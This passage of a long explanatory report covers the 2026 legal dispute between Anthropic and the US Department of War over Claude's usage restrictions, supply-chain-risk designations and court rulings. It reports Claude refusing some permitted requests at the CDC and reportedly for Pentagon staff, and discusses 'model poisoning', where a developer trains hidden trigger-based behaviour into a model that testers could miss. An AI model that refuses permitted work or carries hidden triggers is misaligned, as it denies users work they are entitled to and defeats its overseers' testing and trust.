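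The need for a clean break also justifies only some of what the government did. It justifies removing Claude from contractors' work for the department, but not forbidding those contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, as Hegseth did on 27 February. The department did not need a clean break to keep Claude off GenAI.mil either, because it chooses the site's models itself and could have left Claude out by not signing an agreement.

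## Anthropic's case: two uses it would not permit

Anthropic agrees that the department was free to leave Claude off GenAI.mil. The company claims that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for two uses, as long as the customer can buy from another supplier.

### How much the military could already do with Claude

Anthropic's usage policy, which is part of its contracts, sets out what customers may do with Claude. The department's version bans two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to sworn testimony quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, describes the second ban as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026),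 published on 26 February, gives the clearest definition of fully autonomous weapons, as those that select and attack targets without any human in the loop.

By that definition, a drone-defence system that an officer can override seems to be outside the ban, because a person is still involved. But the contract phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is vaguer.

Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for most other military work, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Amodei said the department was already using it for operational planning and simulation, among other things. Anthropic's civilian customers, by contrast, may not use Claude to design weapons, exploit weaknesses in computer systems or watch people without their consent. Anthropic also made Claude Gov less likely than the civilian model to refuse requests about military operations or threats.

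The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic therefore objected to Claude helping the military kill people without a person overseeing it, but not to such help in general.

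PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* reports that Amodei told CBS News Anthropic had no objection to about 98 or 99 percent of the military's uses. This is his own estimate, and even a rare use can matter a great deal to a commander. But it suggests that he saw little disagreement over practical work, as opposed to the principle of who sets the limits.

### Autonomous weapons: Claude makes mistakes

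Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can give different answers to the same question. Its output can also be false but sound certain. Such errors do little harm in a draft memo that somebody reads before sending, but nobody can catch them when a weapon picks a target and fires without review. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the result could be dead American troops or civilians. The company had never trained or tested Claude for this use.

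Amodei's second reason in his statement was that autonomous weapons, without proper oversight, can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He wrote that the guardrails such weapons need "don't exist today".

He does not oppose these weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, which he says it did not accept. The Decoder noted that in his January essay he ruled out domestic mass surveillance absolutely, but not autonomous weapons. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons therefore looks temporary, because Anthropic would have less reason to keep it as its models became more reliable.

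One could object that the department tests its own weapons and can decide for itself what is reliable enough. Amodei answered in his January email that Anthropic knows how its models fail, but that better supports a warning than a ban, since a warned customer could still choose to take the risk. Anthropic replies that it "will not knowingly provide a product" that endangers troops and civilians, which is a reasonable position for a manufacturer to take about its own product, even if the department's engineers would judge the risk differently.

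### Surveillance: the law has a gap

Reliability matters less to the argument about surveillance, because a model that made no mistakes could be an even better tool for watching people.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But a government agency can buy similar records from a commercial data broker without a warrant. In his statement, Amodei lists records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations among the things the government can buy. Each record reveals little alone, and combining them for millions of people would once have taken a huge number of analysts. AI can do this automatically, so the labor required no longer protects people's privacy. Amodei told Michael by email that existing law "was not written to address" what AI now makes possible.

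The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported this argument in the D.C. Circuit. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They add that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of the constitutional protection for data people have shared with companies, and that existing protections are hard to enforce. Their sources include a 2021 New York Times report about intelligence analysts using Americans' smartphone location data without warrants.

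If the groups are right about the law, an "any lawful use" clause would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei told Michael that one draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web.

He also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An analyst with a proper, limited task could therefore accidentally end up with a mass of private data.

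### Would the department have done these things?

The department says it does not intend to use AI for either purpose. Anthropic could reply that, if so, two written exceptions would have restricted the department very little.

There are also reasons not to rely on the department's intentions. Its position on the restrictions had already changed when a new official arrived, and a later official could change the policy on surveillance or weapons just as quickly. The two sides may also mean different things by "mass surveillance". An official who takes it to mean illegal spying can honestly deny any interest in it while still wanting to analyse records that the government has bought legally. By Anthropic's account, the department still wanted to do this on the last afternoon of the talks.

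### Should a private company set the limits?

The department's main objection is that elected officials should decide such questions. Amodei partly agrees. In an interview dated 28 February and transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set formal guardrails because the technology is moving faster than the law. Both sides can therefore accept that Congress should have the last word on surveillance. But until it acts, the department wants to do anything the law doesn't forbid, while Anthropic wants to withhold its product from a use it considers dangerous.

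In February 2026, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems. For a while, this made Anthropic's refusal more like a rule than an ordinary supplier's refusal, which leaves the customer free to buy from someone else.

Anthropic's best answer to this problem is its offer to help with a changeover, since a company trying to use the military's dependence on Claude as leverage would have had little reason to make it easier to leave. In his 26 February statement, Amodei promised that if the department dropped Claude, Anthropic would help it move to another supplier without disrupting military planning or operations. Anthropic would keep its models available for as long as the move took, on the terms it had already proposed, which included the two restrictions. He repeated the offer after the designation in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (5 March 2026), saying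 Anthropic would supply its models at "nominal cost" during the transition, with continued support from its engineers.

Amodei also denied that Anthropic wanted any part in military decisions, writing on 5 March that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decision-making. A ban on a type of use is settled before anyone plans an operation and applies to every operation, whereas a company with an approval role would judge each one separately. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict the chain of decisions beyond its usage policy.

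Michael's account of the December meeting is the main evidence against this, but his example of a missile attack fits the restrictions poorly. NBC News reported on 25 February that Anthropic says the military can use its AI for missile defence, and Anthropic cites that report in its complaint. On that reading, an officer facing incoming missiles wouldn't need to call anyone. But the report came out almost three months after the meeting, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders told Michael there.

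### A limit that Anthropic cannot check

Other critics think the restrictions are too weak. Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce the usage policy, which the California court called "a purely contractual limit". Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, The Intercept reported.

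The Intercept had sued to obtain more than 400 pages of the department's contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that this close cooperation "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". The phrase "autonomous systems" doesn't contradict Anthropic's position, since the company accepts partly autonomous weapons and offered to do research on fully autonomous ones. But Goodfriend's doubt is still serious, because Anthropic depends on the department's word that it keeps to the contract.

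Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced the two limits through safeguards built into its models. The safeguards might lead Claude to refuse some requests. But Anthropic says it can influence the models' behaviour only before the military starts using them, so it would not learn whether the safeguards had worked.

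The restrictions are therefore only as strong as the department's willingness to honour its contracts. They still have some force, because government lawyers read contracts and officials can point to a written ban when asked to do what it forbids. The department evidently expected the two terms to bind it, since it could have signed in the autumn and avoided months of argument if it had planned to ignore them.

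### Who backed Anthropic in court

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the Section 4713 designation, and many supporters filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from people who are not parties to a case. They included former service secretaries (the civilian heads of branches such as the Army and Navy), retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic moral theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also signed on in their personal capacities, although their employers compete with Anthropic for the department's business.

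The ACLU and CDT based their argument on privacy and said the court should treat Anthropic's campaign for limits on surveillance as speech on a matter of great public concern. In California, five groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute, asked for a ruling in Anthropic's favour in Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Another brief in that case called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder", a phrase the judge quoted in her March ruling, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

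Four technology trade associations made a more commercial argument, which doesn't depend on whether the two restrictions are wise. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they warned that if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a finding of security risk, the procurement rules written by Congress protect no one. Companies would then have to consider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The dispute was already affecting some companies, which had used Claude to help create products for the department and didn't know whether they had to rebuild them.

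OpenAI belongs to one of the four, the Information Technology Industry Council. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater while investors scramble* quotes an OpenAI representative, LaRossa, saying the company was working to get the designation removed. OpenAI had just signed its own agreement with the department and stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so its opposition to the designation is some evidence that the industry's worry was real.

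Despite this support, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's petition on 25 September (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

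## Could Anthropic interfere with Claude once the military had it?

Hegseth justified the designations by citing what Anthropic might do to Claude, so the case against the company depends partly on what it can do. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might interfere with Claude "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The department also feared that Anthropic could deliver Claude with hidden faults.

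People debating this question tend to treat three risks as one. Anthropic might switch off or alter a model already running in a military system. It might train a hidden fault into a new version before delivery. Or Claude might refuse a lawful request because of its ordinary training, without anyone at Anthropic intending to harm the military. The court record almost rules out interference with a running model. It contains no evidence of hidden faults, though nobody can fully exclude them, and it contains at least one real case of refusals.

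### How Claude Gov reaches a military system

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Somebody has to load that file onto computers before anyone can use it, and whoever runs those computers controls the model. The department or its contractors run the computers for Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in putting a model on the department's systems is to provide it to the department or a main contractor. Military staff then use it through partner companies' platforms.

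Before a new Claude model goes into operation, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback. The cloud companies, unlike the department, may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The court did not name them, but Anthropic disclosed in its Washington brief that Google and Amazon's cloud business each own at least 10% of it.

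After approval, the model stays exactly as Anthropic delivered it. Anthropic can't send it a small update, as a phone maker does with an app. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, and the department then tests that model and decides whether to install it in place of the old one. This also answers Michael's worry about "drift", since new data can't degrade a model that takes none in. (A fixed model's knowledge of the world does go out of date, but that happens to every supplier's model.)

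Anthropic sees almost nothing of how the department uses Claude and can't read its prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a reduced version of these safeguards, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block or change an answer. Anthropic has no access to the scores.

All this describes existing deployments of Claude Gov, because Claude was not on GenAI.mil. But the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environments for models on that site, so Anthropic would presumably have had no more control there.

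### Switching off or altering a running model

The evidence on access comes mainly from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They explained how the company's models work and how the models reach the government. On this evidence, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that the company told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in April.

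Both witnesses work for Anthropic and have an obvious interest in the answer. But the department and its contractors run the systems in question, so they were well placed to rebut the witnesses. The government filed no evidence contradicting them, and its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for one of their own arguments. This makes the declarations much stronger evidence than a company's statements about itself usually are.

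The government also changed its position. On 24 March, a week after warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". At the California court's hearing on 30 July, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that the department had moved to a new theory only after the company showed that the old one was wrong, according to Parloff's live account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

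Anthropic can cut customers off from a model when it controls the service through which they reach it. On 12 June, the company announced that it was disabling access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had received a government order to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic has said about Claude Gov, because the company doesn't control the systems that run that model.

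In the months after the designation, the department kept using Claude while it moved to other suppliers. This gave Anthropic plenty of opportunity to interfere if it had been both hostile and able to do so. By late August, the government had still not pointed to any attempt.

Anthropic could still have put pressure on the department by refusing to supply the next model. That would matter to a military that wants new models within 30 days of release. But the old model would keep working, and the department would know that Anthropic had withheld the new one.

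### Hidden behaviour trained in before delivery

The government's lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might subvert a new version of Claude before handing it over. This is possible in principle. A developer could train a model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a particular phrase, date or place name. Testers would miss the fault unless they happened to type the trigger. They couldn't find it by inspecting the model's weights either, because nobody can yet work out from those billions of numbers everything a model will do.

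James Harlow, who argued the case for the Justice Department in July, said the military can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specification, but can't do this with a frontier AI model. He added that Anthropic has privileged access to its models and could build new policy positions into them without telling the Pentagon. Because the Pentagon needs the latest models, he argued, it would have to wonder with each new one whether Anthropic had added another guardrail.

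Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, asked whether this was really so different from other equipment. A shipment of drones, for instance, might contain software that makes them self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI models are far larger and more opaque than hardware, or even than traditional software.

This is the department's best remaining argument. If tests can't reveal everything a model will do, the buyer has to rely partly on the maker's honesty, and it makes sense to rely less on a maker whose intentions the buyer doubts. Two of the three appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, seemed sympathetic in May. Bloomberg reported that they suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to justify the department's decision. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also complained that Lin's August ruling gave too little weight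 to "operational uncertainty".

The evidence for the argument is weaker. The government offered nothing to show that the department's tests would miss a fault that Anthropic had introduced. Michael mentioned an audit to look for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" in the Anthropic technology already in use, but the government never claimed to have found any. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it could keep using a tested version while it examined the next one.

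Every supplier's model is opaque. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could also contain hidden faults, and the department put all three on GenAI.mil. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession covers only the technology, so the department could still say that it trusted Anthropic less than the other companies.

Mongan argued that a real saboteur would promise the department anything and then do its damage quietly, rather than take a public stand on usage restrictions. This argument is more convincing against the fear of a secret enemy than against the fear of a company acting on principle. A company that openly forbids a use might also train its model to resist that use, and see nothing dishonest in doing so.

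### Refusals that come from ordinary training

Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that sets out how it should behave. Kaplan described its principles as including "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom. These principles are too general to settle in advance how Claude will respond to every unusual wartime request, so it might refuse something Anthropic would have allowed.

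Refusals are easier to find than a hidden trigger, because testers can type in the requests they expect to make and see whether the model refuses. The user normally notices a refusal too, and can try another model, but this helps little in an emergency if no other model is available.

The main example comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The California order does not describe the prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and a commercial model would tend to be cautious on that subject, which may help explain the refusals. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had limited the model maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The solution did take some time, since an email in the record from the contract talks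 describes the issue as "almost resolved".

At the July hearing, Harlow used the case to show how the department's fear might come true. A guardrail had stopped government staff from doing something they were allowed to do, and the same could happen when lives were at stake. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which weakens the comparison with Claude Gov.

The Pentagon says Claude also refused tasks for Pentagon staff, according to Courthouse News. If so, those refusals would be more relevant than the ones at the CDC. But the California order describes none of them, and Ramasamy testified that, outside the talks over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and would learn of a refusal only if somebody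 reported it.

### The executive's question about a military operation

In the other incident, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The department treated the comment as a sign of what the company might do to future models.

Lin asked at the hearing what the executive had said. Harlow answered that the question was not suitable for the public record because it concerned active military operations, but that the executive had questioned whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in this operation. Lin asked whether the record ruled out a more innocent meaning, such as doubt about whether using the product in that situation was a good idea, and Harlow said it did. In her order four weeks later, Lin found that the record left the nature of the concern open.

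Harlow said the main contractor was also worried that anyone at Anthropic had asked at all. He argued that the question pointed to a "corporate moral judgment" that the company might build into a later version of Claude. Mongan replied that even if the department's account was correct, one executive had asked a third party a question and nobody had tried to interfere. Anthropic's leaders had also told Hegseth in person that they had no interest in interfering with operations.

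The incident is some evidence of attitudes at Anthropic, or at least of one executive's attitudes, but it is not evidence that the company could act on them. If anything, it fits Anthropic's account that it can see little of how the military uses Claude, because an executive who could watch Claude at work would have had less need to raise the matter with a vendor.

### How the two courts read the same evidence

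Lin concluded that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's decision in the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, the refusals government users had encountered, and the dispute over the operation.

The judges may disagree less about the technology than these conclusions suggest. Before ruling, the D.C. Circuit had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker, which quoted the question, predicted that the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would fail if the court accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. But the majority could uphold the designation without finding such access, because Anthropic plainly shapes Claude before delivery. The judges disagreed over whether that ordinary influence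 counted as a security risk when the department distrusted the company.

Better evidence could settle some of the factual questions. The contractors' access logs and system designs would show whether Anthropic has any route into a running model. The executive's exact words would show whether the department had reason to be alarmed. Hidden faults are harder to rule out, because even a clean audit can't prove that a model has no trigger. To compare refusals, the department could give Claude Gov and the models it accepted the same lawful military requests and count how often each refuses.

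## Was the ban retaliation? The California court's ruling

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 to guard against sabotage, because the military was buying computer systems from a global industry and an enemy could tamper with them along the way. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine the system, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy through it or degrade it. In instructions from 2012, the department said the threat came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". By designating Anthropic, Hegseth was therefore officially treating it as a potential saboteur. No American company had received this label before, and Wilczynski and colleagues report that Anthropic was still the only one in September.

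The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems and bar contractors from buying its products for those systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

A contractor normally gets a chance to object before the government bars it from federal work. Section 3252 omits that procedure, presumably because most saboteurs would be foreign. Instead, the secretary has to complete several steps first:

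- He consults procurement officials or other relevant officials.
- He determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
- He notifies committees of Congress, explaining which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.
- Under the department's own regulations, he must also have a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

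In her 59-page order of 27 August, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the ban under this law and the Constitution. She considered both February directives and the Section 3252 designation, but not the Section 4713 designation, which was before the D.C. Circuit. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

### Free speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

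The government argued that the case involved only contract negotiations, not speech. Lin disagreed. In *Janus* (2018), a public-sector union case, the Supreme Court had recognised that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic was arguing about how far the government should be able to use advanced AI, a question that goes well beyond the terms of one contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech.

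In judging motive, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Both said Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the department change suppliers. The term could also refer to the leverage Anthropic had while Claude was the only model on classified systems.

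The Michael memo is harder to explain without retaliation. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and gave its public statements as a reason to distrust it. Lin also noted that Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, which she thought made little sense unless they wanted to make a public example of the company.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the ban came only after it refused to drop its restrictions. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone questioning the company's trustworthiness. Two years is an overstatement, because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude only since November 2024. The government's lawyers cited one message from the negotiating emails as a sign of distrust.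 In it, Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the department.

Lin also emphasised that the ban came one day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. This timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because Hegseth had set the 27 February deadline in a private meeting two days before the statement and threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused his terms. Going by that threat, the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin's partial answer was that the dispute was already in the press when Hegseth made the threat.

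The department's lawyers weakened this point by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She took this as conceding that the company would have been banned even if it had accepted the "any lawful use" clause, so its refusal could not by itself explain the ban. She may have read too much into it, because a lawyer's description of a risk in June doesn't establish what Hegseth would have done in February. But the government had the burden of proof on this question, and it had little else to offer.

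The government also asked for the more lenient *Pickering* test, which gives it more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer. Courts have extended the test to the government's dealings with contractors. Lin held that it covers decisions such as ending a contract or refusing to award one, but not an order telling other companies to shun a supplier. She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too, because the measures went far beyond what was needed to deal with a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

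At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. According to Parloff, she was surprised that James Harlow, the government's lawyer, couldn't answer yes to what seemed an easy question. Harlow said he did not want to rule out an argument in a future case. In her order, Lin cited this exchange as a sign of where the government's position could lead.

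Lin also had to address a recent ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Earlier in 2026, it had rejected a federal employees' union's claim that an executive order was retaliation. It held that a few hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin found that case different because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the directives themselves. On appeal, the government would probably rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

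### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests. Damage to reputation alone does not usually trigger this requirement, but it can if the government also removes a legal right. Lawyers call this rule "stigma-plus". The classic case, from 1971, concerned a law under which officials publicly posted the names of heavy drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Nine days before Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

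The label and the accusations that went with it stigmatized Anthropic, which also lost its legal right to be considered for government work on the same terms as everyone else. The government argued that Anthropic's reputation hadn't suffered, citing reports of its growing revenue in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the ban by then.

She held that the government should have warned Anthropic before acting, shown it the unclassified material and let it reply at least in writing. The government can skip these steps in an emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But the department controlled when it installed any new version of Claude, so it had time to ask questions first. Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, which does not suggest an emergency. Secrecy did not justify skipping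 the steps either, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

Lin thought a warning could have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to models already in military use.

Lin accepted that the government could often make a Section 3252 designation without advance notice, for example against foreign suppliers with no due process rights. She treated Anthropic differently because it was an American company with substantial federal business and the government had shown no urgency.

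### Procurement law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency lacked the authority to make it, skipped a required procedure or had no reasoned basis for it, and Lin found all three faults.

The clearest case was Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised it. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he had no such power. But he never withdrew the order, and in March the lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. Contractors had good reason to obey, because the department could punish them quietly by not hiring them again. Several law firms had sent alerts suggesting that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

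Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk. Michael had written that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions, and that this "triggers the legal definition". Lin replied that the definition concerns covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and publicly defended its refusal. If that were enough, she reasoned, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

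The government argued that courts should defer to the department's predictions about security. This was a reasonable argument, since nobody can prove in advance that a supplier will commit sabotage, and the law refers only to a risk. Lin accepted that she owed the department deference, but she found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning anything covert. It remains unsettled how much evidence a secretary needs before acting on distrust, and the D.C. Circuit later required much less than Lin had when it applied Section 4713.

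The procedural failures were simpler. Hegseth stated that no milder measures were available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered any. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the required discussion of alternatives. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a 2025 reorganisation, but he did not say that the department had changed its regulation.

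The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information and that nobody could know what Congress would have done if he had briefed it properly.

Finally, Lin found that the department's reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only earlier document supporting it was a contractor's background report from 26 February, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which officials had reconsidered a decision after stating a preference, but those officials had taken six weeks to do so. Lin also counted the department's changing account of the technical risk against it.

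Other agencies had acted on Trump's directive, many of them within hours. Lin held that eight of them had imposed sanctions without legal authority: the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She reached the same conclusion about the Department of War. The agencies had described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping", but many had openly said they were carrying out the president's order.

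### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic had also claimed that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him authority to issue it. Lin rejected this claim because Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She found the order unlawful on other grounds, and she didn't rule that a president may order every agency to boycott a company.

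The company also lost its sanctions claim against five agencies: the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA. The record did not show that these agencies had reached a final decision, although they had taken steps to comply with the directive. The loss made little practical difference, because Anthropic still won its free-speech and due process claims against them. It lost every claim against four other bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, because it had no evidence that they had carried out the ban.

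### "Very close" to a deal

Throughout the order, Lin argued that the government had not acted as if it believed its own warnings. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude. On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close". Later that spring, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

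The email was not part of the department's official record of its decision. Lin admitted it as evidence of pretext, but she wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Still, the department could have been bargaining hard with a company it really distrusted. A customer can distrust the maker of a product it needs, and that distrust matters more as the customer's dependence grows. Hegseth's two threats seem less contradictory on this view, since either would have ended Anthropic's ability to set terms. Michael might also have thought he could trust Anthropic again if it was willing to sign the clause.

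The government's lawyers said that if the dispute had been about speech, the department would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. Harlow added at the hearing that the government may use speech as evidence of intent, so it could consider Anthropic's public hostility when judging what the company might do. Lin thought instead that officials were negotiating with the company in private while punishing it in public. She accepted that the department might have "quietly made a deal" afterwards, but thought this supported the retaliation claim.

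A threat, a deadline, a penalty and a new offer look at least as much like an attempt to force a deal as like revenge for criticism. But that motive would not justify the designation either. Congress intended Section 3252 to protect systems from sabotage, and a secretary may not use it simply to improve his bargaining position. If the department really distrusted Anthropic, a contract would have helped only if it could reduce the danger, and the department's lawyers told Lin that it could not. If Michael believed that on 4 March, it is hard to see why he wanted a deal.

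The bargaining explanation mainly weakens the free-speech ruling, which depends on why officials acted. If Hegseth mostly wanted to make Anthropic accept the clause, he might have imposed the same penalty on a company that refused without speaking publicly. Lin's findings about the skipped steps and the order to contractors hold whatever Hegseth's motive was.

### What Lin ordered

Lin explained in the August order why Anthropic was entitled to relief and set out the terms in a separate one. According to Wilczynski and colleagues, she did the following:

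- She declared that the government's measures violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act.
- She forbade the government to implement or enforce the February directives.
- She set aside the Section 3252 designation and sent the matter back to the department.
- She set aside Hegseth's order to contractors and the actions other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive.

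The government had asked Lin to send the designation back to the department to correct its mistakes, without cancelling it. The D.C. Circuit had done this in *Hesai*, but it had found only procedural errors in that case. Lin refused because Anthropic did not meet the definition at all, and because the government had shown no harm from more than five months without the designation.

The government also argued that cancelling the measures made an injunction unnecessary. Lin replied that cancellation would not stop agencies from following Trump's directive again or protect Anthropic from new retaliation. The injunction applied to the agencies but not to Trump, who was not a party to the case.

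Lin denied the government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had already complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

Sending the designation back left the department free to try again. At the July hearing, Harlow predicted the department would probably fix any procedural errors and reach the same decision. Michael Mongan, representing Anthropic, said he saw no lawful way for it to do so. Because Lin ruled that Anthropic doesn't meet the definition, fixing the procedural errors alone would not be enough to support a new designation.

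Lin also did not order the department to put Claude on GenAI.mil. She wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she allowed it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The department could therefore add ChatGPT and Grok without Claude four days after her ruling and still comply with her order. MeriTalk reported that officials had described the move away from Anthropic as well advanced before she ruled.

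### The March injunction and the appeals

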